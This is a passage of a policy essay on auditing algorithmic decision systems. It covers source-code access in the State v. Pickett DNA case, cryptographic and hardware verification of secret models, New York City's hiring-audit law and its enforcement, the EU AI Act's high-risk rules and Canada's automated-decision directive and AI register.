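Vendors have a serious argument for keeping their programs closed. A patent still protects an invention after it is published, but a trade secret loses most of its value once competitors know it, and a court cannot undo the disclosure. A small vendor's whole business may depend on one program. If every sale to a government meant opening the code, good vendors might sell elsewhere and leave agencies with worse software. Vendors could also argue that the public cares whether the results are right, and that an auditor can test this without seeing the code.

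This argument succeeded at first in a New Jersey murder case. In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Some of the DNA was too scarce or too mixed for traditional analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company. Its program TrueAllele, a competitor of STRmix, identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the gun and the mask.

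Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, replied that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that the code gave his company an advantage over them. He also said that the code had about 170,000 lines, and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all.

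In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett, Jonathan Ferrara, and William Conyers* (2020), the Superior Court trial judge refused the defense's request for TrueAllele's code. He reasoned that many studies had validated TrueAllele and that crime laboratories use it without seeing the code. The state had also offered to let the defense's expert view the code at the prosecutor's office and take notes.

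### Why courts can protect a secret without hiding it

Courts in patent cases already make companies show their code to their rivals. *Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty* (Michaels, 2023) explains that protective orders limit who may see the code and punish misuse. A typical order lets the other side's expert read the code on a computer with no outside connection while someone from the company watches. Michaels finds it perverse that courts more often refuse such access to criminal defendants, who could lose their liberty and are in no position to compete with the company.

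In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Rebecca Wexler argues that trade secrets should have no special privilege in criminal cases. Under her proposal, a company could not refuse to disclose relevant evidence merely because it was a trade secret, but a judge could still reject an abusive request or issue a protective order to keep the secret from the public.

Part of the article's argument is historical. In a review for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, Pamela Samuelson recounts that courts at first recognized no trade secret privilege. In the early twentieth century, Judge Learned Hand opposed one because he valued finding the truth over protecting commercial secrets, while John Wigmore, who wrote a leading treatise on evidence, supported it. A model code adopted Wigmore's position, but only for civil cases.

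In 1991, California became the first state to extend the trade secret privilege to criminal cases. The extension was meant to keep secrets from the public rather than from defendants. But in 2015, a California appeals court used the privilege to overturn an order to give Martell Chubbs, who faced the death penalty, the code of a forensic program. No appeals court had applied the privilege in this way before.

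Wexler also disputes the claim that companies need secrecy to justify their investment. According to the law blog Written Description (2017), Natalie Ram argues that trade secrecy is unnecessary for efficient innovation in this field and that governments could support development with prizes or grants. In *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, Graves and Katyal (2021) argue that some of companies' newer trade secrecy claims cover information that is not a trade secret.

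Wexler's argument is strongest in criminal cases, where the defendant has the most to lose. Someone contesting a fraud score would usually be in a civil or administrative proceeding, where the trade secret privilege has a longer history. But the privilege is justified there mainly because the parties are often business competitors, and a benefits claimant is no more likely than a criminal defendant to compete with the vendor.

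### The appeal in *State v. Pickett*

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed the trial judge. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," the judges wrote. They ordered access to the code under a protective order, along with records of testing, known bugs and changes to the program.

The two sides had already tried to negotiate. Cybergenetics wanted to record the expert on video, allow only handwritten notes and impose an automatic fine of $1,000,000 for any breach. The expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that he would be unable to run the code or document his work properly. Perlin's figure of eight and a half years supports Adams, since nobody can inspect 170,000 lines well with only handwritten notes. The defense proposed letting the expert use analysis software and copy relevant lines into a sealed report, while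 barring anyone with an interest in competing software.

The judges also saw limits in the validation studies. PCAST, a group of scientists advising the president, had said in 2016 that independent reviewers should check both the scientific method and whether the software carries it out correctly. Nobody outside Cybergenetics had checked whether TrueAllele's software carried out its method correctly. The advocacy group Upturn pointed out that the version used against Pickett was newer than every study the state cited.

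Earlier code reviews had found faults. According to the court, a review of FST, a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions, showed in 2017 that the program was unreliable and did not work as intended. The court also cited errors in a breathalyzer and in STRmix. But STRmix (2021) replied that the briefs in the case had made some incorrect statements about its software.

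The ruling applies only to new DNA software of this kind, at a hearing on whether the science is reliable enough for a trial. The defendant must show a particular need for access, and a judge considers whether an expert supports the request, how specific it is, how to protect the company's secrets and anything else relevant to the case. The court did not find that TrueAllele had made a mistake.

The protective order must also have "teeth," and Criminal Legal News lists suspension of a professional license and criminal contempt among the penalties the court had in mind. In *State v. Arteaga*, the same court, in an opinion by Judge Mawla (2023), reversed an order denying a defendant information about facial recognition software. Police and prosecutors can still invoke another ground for secrecy. *Law Enforcement Privilege*, a law review article, describes how they withhold details of investigative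 methods while relying on the results.

An audit can use similar safeguards without a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms at the company's offices, or a remote connection that lets auditors run tests without being able to copy the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, where the secrets are more dangerous than those in a fraud-scoring system. The main difference from a lawsuit is that a protective order may seal the expert's findings as well as the code, while a public audit would publish the findings and keep only the code secret.

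### Can an agency prove something about a secret program?

Cryptography can let an auditor check some facts about a program without reading it. The simplest tool is a commitment, which commonly uses a hash. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one comma in the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically work backward from the hash to the file.

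In January, the agency puts its points and its cut-off in a file, adds a long random number and publishes the file's hash. In June, it gives the file privately to an auditor, who recalculates the hash. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed since January. Without the random number, a rival who knew everything except the cut-off could calculate the hash for all 101 possible cut-offs and see which one matched the published hash.

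A commitment proves that the agency kept the same file, but not that it used the file to decide anyone's claim. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a result follows from the secret rule in that file without revealing the rule. Kroll and colleagues use both tools to verify procedural regularity.

Suppose a claimant's score of 84 consists of 25 points for a shared account, 40 for a gap in reported wages and 19 for a recent move. The agency publishes a separate commitment to each number, of a type that people can add together without seeing the numbers. The claimant adds the three commitments that apply to her. The agency then reveals only the total, and she can check that it is 84. This confirms that her score follows from the published commitments without showing her how many points the shared account added.

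The results can still reveal part of the secret. If another claimant has the same facts except for the shared account, the two can compare scores and work out the 25 points. The proof also can't show that 25 is a sensible number, or that the claimant moved recently. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), such proofs take far too much computing power to be practical for large language models.

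Bicakci proposes using special hardware instead. His example is a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals, and keeps the model and its scoring criteria secret so that applicants can't write to please it. The method, remote attestation, works as follows:

1. The agency records a hash of the applicant's original file. It then converts the file to plain text and records a hash of that version too.
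2. A protected area of a computer chip loads the model, the criteria and the instructions. The chip calculates a hash of them and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. An outside verifier compares this hash with a public list of approved versions, which the agency signed when it adopted its policy.
4. The model scores the proposal inside the protected area. Before the score leaves, the system signs a record that contains the score, the time and all the hashes.

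An appeals board could use the record to confirm that the approved model scored the right file and that nobody altered the score. A panel of people would still make the funding decision.

Bicakci notes that attestation does not show that the model is accurate or unbiased, or that the criteria are good. It also depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer. An agency that controls the list of approved versions has a conflict of interest, so he would prefer an independent body to keep the list. His paper proposes a design but does not report a trial of it, and he leaves agencies to measure the cost.

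### Access as a term of the contract

A public agency has the most bargaining power over a vendor before it signs the contract. Houston's school district did not secure access for auditors before signing with SAS, and would later have had to ask SAS to grant it voluntarily or go to court.

A contract for the fraud score could give an auditor chosen by the state a working copy of the program, the list of points and the old cases they were based on. It could require the vendor to keep every version, announce changes in advance and make its engineers available for questions. The auditor would promise not to reveal the code but could publish error rates without the vendor's approval. If the vendor refused access, the agency could withhold payment.

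Many agencies rely on a vendor's own written answers instead. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed copies of a form that asks vendors 23 open questions about their AI systems. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 and interviewed 19 people who worked for vendors or governments.

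Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on that. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods." Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset that an agency could have used to compare products.

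These forms don't show what vendors would tell an auditor in confidence. Vendors filled them in voluntarily, and the coalition keeps them in a registry that works partly as a marketplace, so vendors had reason to treat them as advertising. They also feared that competitors would get their answers through public records requests. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation and adding independent audits, pilots or tests. If an auditor inspected the code at the vendor's office and left no copy with the agency, a records request would be less likely to expose it.

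Some vendors couldn't have answered fully even in private, because they build on a larger company's model and don't know what data that company used. The agency's contract does not bind the larger company. The agency can require the vendor to obtain audit rights from its supplier, but a small county has little influence over a company that sells the same model to millions of customers. The county may have to choose a simpler product, or use its own case files to find out how often the system is wrong.

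## What has New York City's bias-audit law shown?

A government agency can use its contract with a vendor to require access for auditors, but a job applicant has no contract with the company whose software screens her, so New York City made employers responsible for the audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first government in the world to require bias audits of commercial software.

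The city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published two drafts of the detailed rules, finished them in April 2023 and began enforcing the law on July 5 of that year.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. It applies even if the software only helps decide who gets an interview. It does not cover software that searches for people to invite to apply, or decisions about pay or dismissal. The job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one.

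An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women. The law disqualifies auditors who helped build, sell or use the tool, who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. But auditors don't need a license or approval from the city, and the vendor may commission the audit.

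The employer must post a summary on its website with the number of applicants in each group, their success rates, the impact ratios and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. It must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool, and what the tool assesses, at least ten business days in advance. A general notice on its careers page is enough. The law says candidates may request "an alternative selection process," but under the department's rules employers do not have to provide one.

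Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one $1,500 violation every day. Missing notices are also separate violations, so the maximum could be higher.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the department's examples, software scores 168 applicants for "culture fit." Twelve of 16 Hispanic men score above the median, but only 3 of 12 Asian women do, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144. The employer might still be breaking federal, state or city anti-discrimination laws, which other agencies enforce.

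### How the final rules narrowed the law

The law covers tools used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the department's rules, a tool meets that description only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

If an employer gives an interview 35 percent of the weight, a written test 35 percent and the software's score 30 percent, the law does not apply. It would apply if the score counted for 40 percent and the other two for 30 percent each. Even at 30 percent, the score could determine who gets the job whenever applicants do about equally well in the interview and the test.

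The department's first draft, in September 2022, also covered employers who used a score to "modify" a conclusion. The law would then have applied to a tool if a recruiter lowered an applicant's rating from "strong" to "average" because of its poor score. The department dropped "modify" in its second draft. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) studied the public comments on the drafts and report in *Auditing Work* that industry lobbying helped shape the definition.

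The final rules are broader in one respect than the drafts, which covered only software that its designers had refined using training and testing data or a similar technique. The department removed that condition, but a computer must still have chosen at least some of the software's inputs or their weights. If an employer's staff picked all the points for a résumé score by hand, the employer would not need an audit.

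Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and an employer that decides its software is outside Local Law 144 files nothing. Taxpayers also work out what they owe, but they file a return that an inspector can check. The facts that would settle whether the law applies, such as how much weight recruiters give a score, are inside the company. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers could use the same product and only one might have to publish an audit.

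Some employers seem to misunderstand the rule. Wright and colleagues found employers stating that they do not rely "solely" on automated tools. This does not exempt them, because sole reliance is only one of the three ways to come under the law. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) contains the same mistake in its description of the law.

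### Why a missing audit may not be a violation

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers. The students acted like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

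These numbers do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may use no such software, and others may have correctly concluded that the rules do not cover theirs. An employer may have sent its notice by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. But some employers may never have heard of the law, or may be using a tool while they wait for an auditor. Others may have hidden a bad result or posted it where few people would look.

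An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, and Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance." Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they do not know how many are required to. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere.

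The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about employers such as shops and warehouses. Some audits were very hard to find. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found results from only five companies soon after enforcement began, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. Wright and colleagues found audits from 14 employers within the first month. A job seeker with less time and no tips would probably find fewer than either.

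Employers may also be choosing to publish the audits with favorable results. The 18 employers had posted 13 distinct reports, and only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down its report before the Cornell study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories.

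The auditors' impressions are not a measurement, but auditors are among the few people who have seen the unpublished results. Employers also have a plausible motive for withholding poor results. A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a company's lawyers might reasonably think a city fine would cost less. The law gives employers who publish no protection from such a lawsuit.

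### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 employers and vendors. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

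Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned for stronger audits, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the Cornell study than it seems to, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and a single low one is enough to count it in the 53 percent. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, where some groups are very small, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In the department's sample audit, selecting one more of the 17 Native American women would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90.

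The rules let auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, though the summary must still give the group's size and success rate. This cutoff handles small numbers poorly because it depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. At a company with 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, which is large enough for a useful comparison. In the "culture fit" example, a group of four men is more than 2 percent and must stay in. In practice, auditors often left out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

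#### Missing race and sex

In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those whose race or sex was known. The department forbids auditors to infer race or sex from names or other data.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose *n* applicants from a group gave their race, the software selected *s* of them, and *x* other applicants gave no answer. If all *x* belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

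*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

In the department's sample audit, the software selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and the impact ratio was 0.84. The race or sex of another 250 applicants was unknown. If all of them were Black and the software rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 27 percent (170 of 640), and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

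When the researchers applied this method to the real audits, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes that the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed instead that they were distributed like the applicants who had answered, the figure fell to 28 percent. Both percentages measure how often the published figures fail to rule out a disparity, not how many tools have one.

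#### Pooled and invented data

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but these often included other employers' applicants. An employer that has used a tool before may rely on an audit of data pooled from many companies, if the employer contributed some of its own records. The rules set no minimum contribution, and the companies may have been hiring for different kinds of jobs. The pymetrics study found that such pooling can hide disparities in individual jobs.

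Readers usually couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues think the audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington probably included results from the same analyses. The rules allow this, but someone applying to JetBlue would want to know how the software treats JetBlue's applicants.

Another 16 percent of the reports used test data, which the rules permit when there are too few real records. The department set no standards for such data, and at least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores are roughly equal across large groups, regardless of how the software treats real people.

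#### The wrong cut-off

For tools that score applicants, the rules require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers choose half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The official calculation gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews the top 20 and 18 of those are men, the selection rates are 18 percent for men and 2 percent for women, a ratio of 0.11.

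Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, warned before enforcement began that this measure cannot reliably detect bias. They argued that the department's first draft, which compared average scores instead, would also miss differences at the top or bottom of the range. They work for Holistic AI, which later produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample.

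#### Errors and verdicts

In 54 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio exceeded 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the rules require. This was usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to use for comparison. The law also requires reports to give the date when the employer began using the tool, but 86 percent omitted it.

The law does not require auditors to say whether a tool passes or fails, but some did. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when data on race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which that auditor failed a tool.

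They make ten recommendations for future laws. Employers should register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and the agency should keep every audit in one public place, in a standard machine-readable format. Employers should also keep old reports online, because some had replaced the 2023 report with the next one at the same web address. Auditors should get deeper access, explain where their data came from, show how missing answers might change the results, and test the cut-offs that employers actually use.

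The remaining proposals are that audits cover characteristics such as age and disability, that auditors follow published guidelines when they give a verdict, that employers name who is responsible for acting on the results, and that regulators penalize noncompliance. Gerchick and colleagues admit that some of this would be hard to do. Testing for disability bias, for example, would require applicants to disclose disabilities to an employer they may not trust.

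### How well has the city enforced the law?

The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective." According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

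Those 17 are not proven violations, and several could involve the same company. Still, the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The department had a workbook for these reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither when it judged possible violations.

The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 line with test complaints about hiring software, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Fixing the phone line would solve only part of the problem, because the department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, and an applicant whose employer never sent a notice may not know that one was used.

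The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, write procedures for handling them and train its staff. It also said it would interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Interviews might reveal how much weight recruiters give a score, which a demonstration alone would not. The law firm DLA Piper told employers to expect stricter enforcement, as did the auditing firm DCI Consulting in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, though both firms gain business from that warning.

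Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new division for research and data analysis. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In a speech that fall, Levine emphasized enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

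These are good reasons to expect more enforcement, but they are not evidence that it has reached hiring software. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025. WilmerHale's November 2026 alert describes a department concerned mostly with pricing, subscriptions and customer service. A bill introduced that month would let the department act faster against unconscionable business practices, but it protects consumers and would do little for job applicants.

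The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. It uses Local Law 144's definition of a hiring tool, so the study may not cover some of the software that Local Law 144 leaves out.

### Is the law too burdensome or too narrow?

Employers can reasonably argue that the law is unclear. DLA Piper says that whether a tool is covered is "highly fact-specific" and recommends asking a lawyer. Recruiters seldom assign exact weights to a score, an interview and a résumé, so an honest employer may not know whether the score counts more than any other factor. One company in the Cornell study posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, also complains of complexity as states and localities add rules.

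The argument about cost is harder to judge, because neither Wright's team nor Gerchick's measured what an audit costs. The cost should be low for employers that buy a popular product, since the vendor can commission one audit for many customers, but an employer that builds its own tool has to pay for the whole audit. Employers are also responsible for software they may not control, because the law puts no duty on the vendor.

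Advocates object that the law leaves out too many tools and too many people, does not cover discrimination based on age, disability or pregnancy, and gives applicants little they can use. Consumer Reports, which took part in the Cornell study, says in *New Research* that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Even an applicant who finds a bad result can do little except not apply, unless the employer agrees to assess her another way.

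A simpler definition would answer both complaints. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. An employer would then know whether it needs an audit without analyzing how its recruiters make decisions, and more applicants would be protected. But more employers would have to pay for audits, including some whose recruiters ignore the scores. Limiting the requirement to tools that process more than a certain number of applicants each year would exempt the smallest employers.

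### Drafting, enforcement or auditing?

Better drafting could have prevented some of the law's failures, and better enforcement could have prevented others. A few would arise in any bias audit.

| Problem | Main source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employers exempt themselves without telling anyone | Drafting | The rules depend on private facts and require no declaration |
| Audits use the median or invented data | Drafting | The department's rules allow both |
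| A bad result has no consequence under this law | Drafting | The council set no limit |
| The city missed possible violations | Enforcement | Staff did not use the procedures they had |
| Complaints went to the wrong place | Enforcement | 311 misrouted most test calls |
| Reports omit the date of first use | Enforcement | The law already requires it |
| Employers withhold bad results | Both | Publishing carries legal risk, and the city rarely notices silence |
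| Race and sex are often unknown | Partly auditing itself | Applicants can decline to answer |
| Results for tiny groups mean little | Auditing itself | Chance can easily produce a low ratio |

Many of the drafting faults are in the department's rules, not the council's law. Under the law, a bias audit "shall include but not be limited to" a test of disparate impact, so the department could have asked for more. But as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also do not specify whether an audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process.

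That last choice matters to an applicant deciding whether to ask for a person to review her instead. If the software's impact ratio for her group is 0.85 and the recruiters' is 0.70, she may be better off with the software, but she may not know this because nobody has to audit the recruiters.

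## Which decisions do other laws cover, and what do they require?

New York City's audit law applies only to hiring and promotion, so it would not cover a state agency's fraud score. Lawmakers elsewhere have tried to cover more kinds of decisions, and each has had to define which software the rules apply to. The European Union lists the uses it covers, Canada's federal government calculates a risk score for each system, and American rules mostly depend on how much the software affects an important decision.

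### The European Union's list

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety parts of regulated products. The others are intended for uses on a list, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains with examples. The list covers specific uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, and essential services and benefits. It is exhaustive, so software for any other use is exempt from these duties, however much harm it does, unless the Commission formally changes the list.

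The fraud score is on the list. The draft describes almost the same system, one that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a caseworker. It classifies this system as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The caseworker's signature doesn't change the classification, since the act classifies a system by its intended purpose. The agency therefore could not use the defense that a person made the final decision, which is available under Article 22 of the GDPR.

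A vendor can exempt a listed system that does only a minor task, such as polishing the language of an evaluation that a manager has already finished. It cannot exempt software that profiles people, as the fraud score does. Under the draft, software that decides which office should handle a claim is outside the list, but software that assesses benefit applications and ranks them by priority is high-risk because it affects when people get their money.

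Any list of covered decisions is somewhat arbitrary. For example, the draft leaves out tax remissions because they are not benefits as such, although a family may need the money just as badly. The act's definition of AI leaves a larger gap, because the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. If the vendor's staff picked the points for the fraud score by hand, the vendor could argue that the act does not apply. Robodebt's averaging formula and the invented income limit in Colorado's benefits system were also rules written by people, so the act would probably have covered neither.

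### Who checks a high-risk system?

For every listed use except some biometric ones, the act lets the vendor check its own product through a procedure called internal control. The vendor reviews its quality management and technical documents against the act, signs a declaration that the system conforms, and registers it in an EU database. National regulators can investigate later, but no outsider has to examine the fraud score before an agency uses it.

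Vendors will rely heavily on technical standards for this review. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a vendor that follows it can claim a "presumption of conformity." The vendor must still obey the law, but anyone who says it hasn't must produce the evidence. A vague standard would therefore protect weak work, much as the standard for DNA software let five very uneven laboratory reports count as compliant.

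The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, says that work began in November 2024 and lists an English draft for November 2026. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the standard covers bias testing, fairness measures and ways to reduce bias. DIN's summary says this includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their ...", which could give vendors a lot of freedom over what to test. If the specification for the fraud score promised equal treatment of men and women but did not mention people in shelters, the vendor might never test for the shelter problem. Because the summary says "includes", the duty may be wider, and the act itself requires vendors to look for bias that could harm fundamental rights.

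CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organizations, decided to speed up this work. If the public consultation on a draft goes well, they will publish it without a formal vote. They will address comments in the next version. The hurry is understandable because vendors badly need the standards, but if a civil rights group finds a weak test in the draft, that test may be published anyway.

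### What the agency must do

The AI Act also requires the public agency using the fraud score to write a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment describes how and how often the agency will use the system, which groups it will affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee it, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The agency sends the results to a regulator, and a summary goes into the EU database.

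This could help a shelter resident if someone at the agency considers shelters while writing it, but nobody has to count the mistaken suspensions a year later. The act also gives the claimant a more direct protection, the right to ask the agency to explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affects her.

### A postponement

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force a week earlier delayed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that rules for listed uses now apply from December 2, 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2, 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, gives the delays as 16 months and 12 months. A European agency could therefore run the fraud score for almost another year without any of the checks described above, although the GDPR already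 applies.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment itself, attributes the delay to late standards and late preparations by national governments, which made compliance harder than expected. This is a fair reason to delay the vendor's conformity review but a weaker one for delaying the agency's impact assessment, because an agency can write down whom its software will affect without a European standard.

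The amendment helps auditors test for bias. European privacy law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and similar matters, so an agency that wanted to test its software for racial bias might have no legal way to do so. The original act made an exception for vendors of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to agencies and companies that use such systems, and to other AI systems, where the data are strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. It also shortens the database entry for systems that vendors have exempted from the high-risk rules. The public will therefore see less about these systems, though vendors must still document their reasons for the exemption and regulators can request that documentation.

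### Canada's risk score

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board Secretariat introduced in 2019, applies to federal departments. It covers software that assists or replaces officials, including systems built on handwritten rules. Canada's federal government runs unemployment insurance, so the directive would cover a Canadian version of the fraud score even if people had chosen all the points.

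Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It asks, for example, whether the people affected are especially vulnerable, whether the effects are reversible, and whether the algorithm is a trade secret. Each answer earns risk points, and the total, as a share of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Share of risk points | Expected effect | Expert review | Final decision |
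|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Slight, brief and reversible | None | Software may decide |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate and short-term | At least one expert | Software may decide |
| III | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person must decide |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | At least two experts | A person must decide |

The department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. If it consults experts, it must publish their review or a plain summary of it. The department chooses the experts, who may be government employees or contractors as well as academics. From level II upward, anyone refused a benefit must get an explanation with the decision. A level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

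Other questions award points for safeguards, such as an audit trail or a way for staff to overrule the software. If the department gets at least 80 percent of those points, it may reduce its risk score by 15 percent. Suppose the fraud score gets 56 percent of the possible risk points, which puts it at level III. The reduction would lower that to 47.6 percent, which is level II, and software could then stop people's payments without a person deciding each case. The department would qualify for the reduction by describing its safeguards, before anybody had tested whether they worked.

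A score still has an advantage over a list, because the duties can rise with the danger. But the department answers the questions about its own project. An official who rates a suspension of benefits as "short-term" because most claimants eventually get their money back will give the project a lower level than one who considers whether claimants can pay their rent in the meantime.

### What Canada's register leaves out

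Canadians can also look for federal systems in a public AI register, which the government released in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed every entry and found 409 systems from 42 organizations, in a government with more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86 percent of the systems were intended for government employees, 44 percent were still in development, and 21 percent used personal information. For another 24 percent, the entry did not specify the data.

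Some entries concern serious decisions, such as the one for SSAName3, a program the border agency uses to flag high-risk travelers and goods. The program draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review its flags. A traveler who missed a flight because of a false match could learn that the program exists, but not whether officers treat a match as a reason to check further or as an instruction they must follow.

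Few entries mention a completed impact assessment. Das and colleagues also cite a separate tracker, run from Western University in Ontario, in which only 4 percent of 303 automated tools had a published government assessment. The figure shows how little the public can read about these tools, but it does not measure how often departments broke the rules, because some of the tools may not have needed an assessment.

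Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications, does not appear in the register, at least under that name. The immigration department has maintained that Chinook contains no AI. If so, leaving it out is consistent with the register's title, but an applicant refused a visa will care more about how the tool shaped the officer's decision than whether it counts as AI.

Das and colleagues read descriptions of the systems but did not test any of them, so they cannot say how many of the 409 work badly. They also cannot say how many of the missing departments use no AI and how many failed to report it. Researchers who looked for hiring audits in New York faced the same uncertainty.

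### How much must the software affect a decision?

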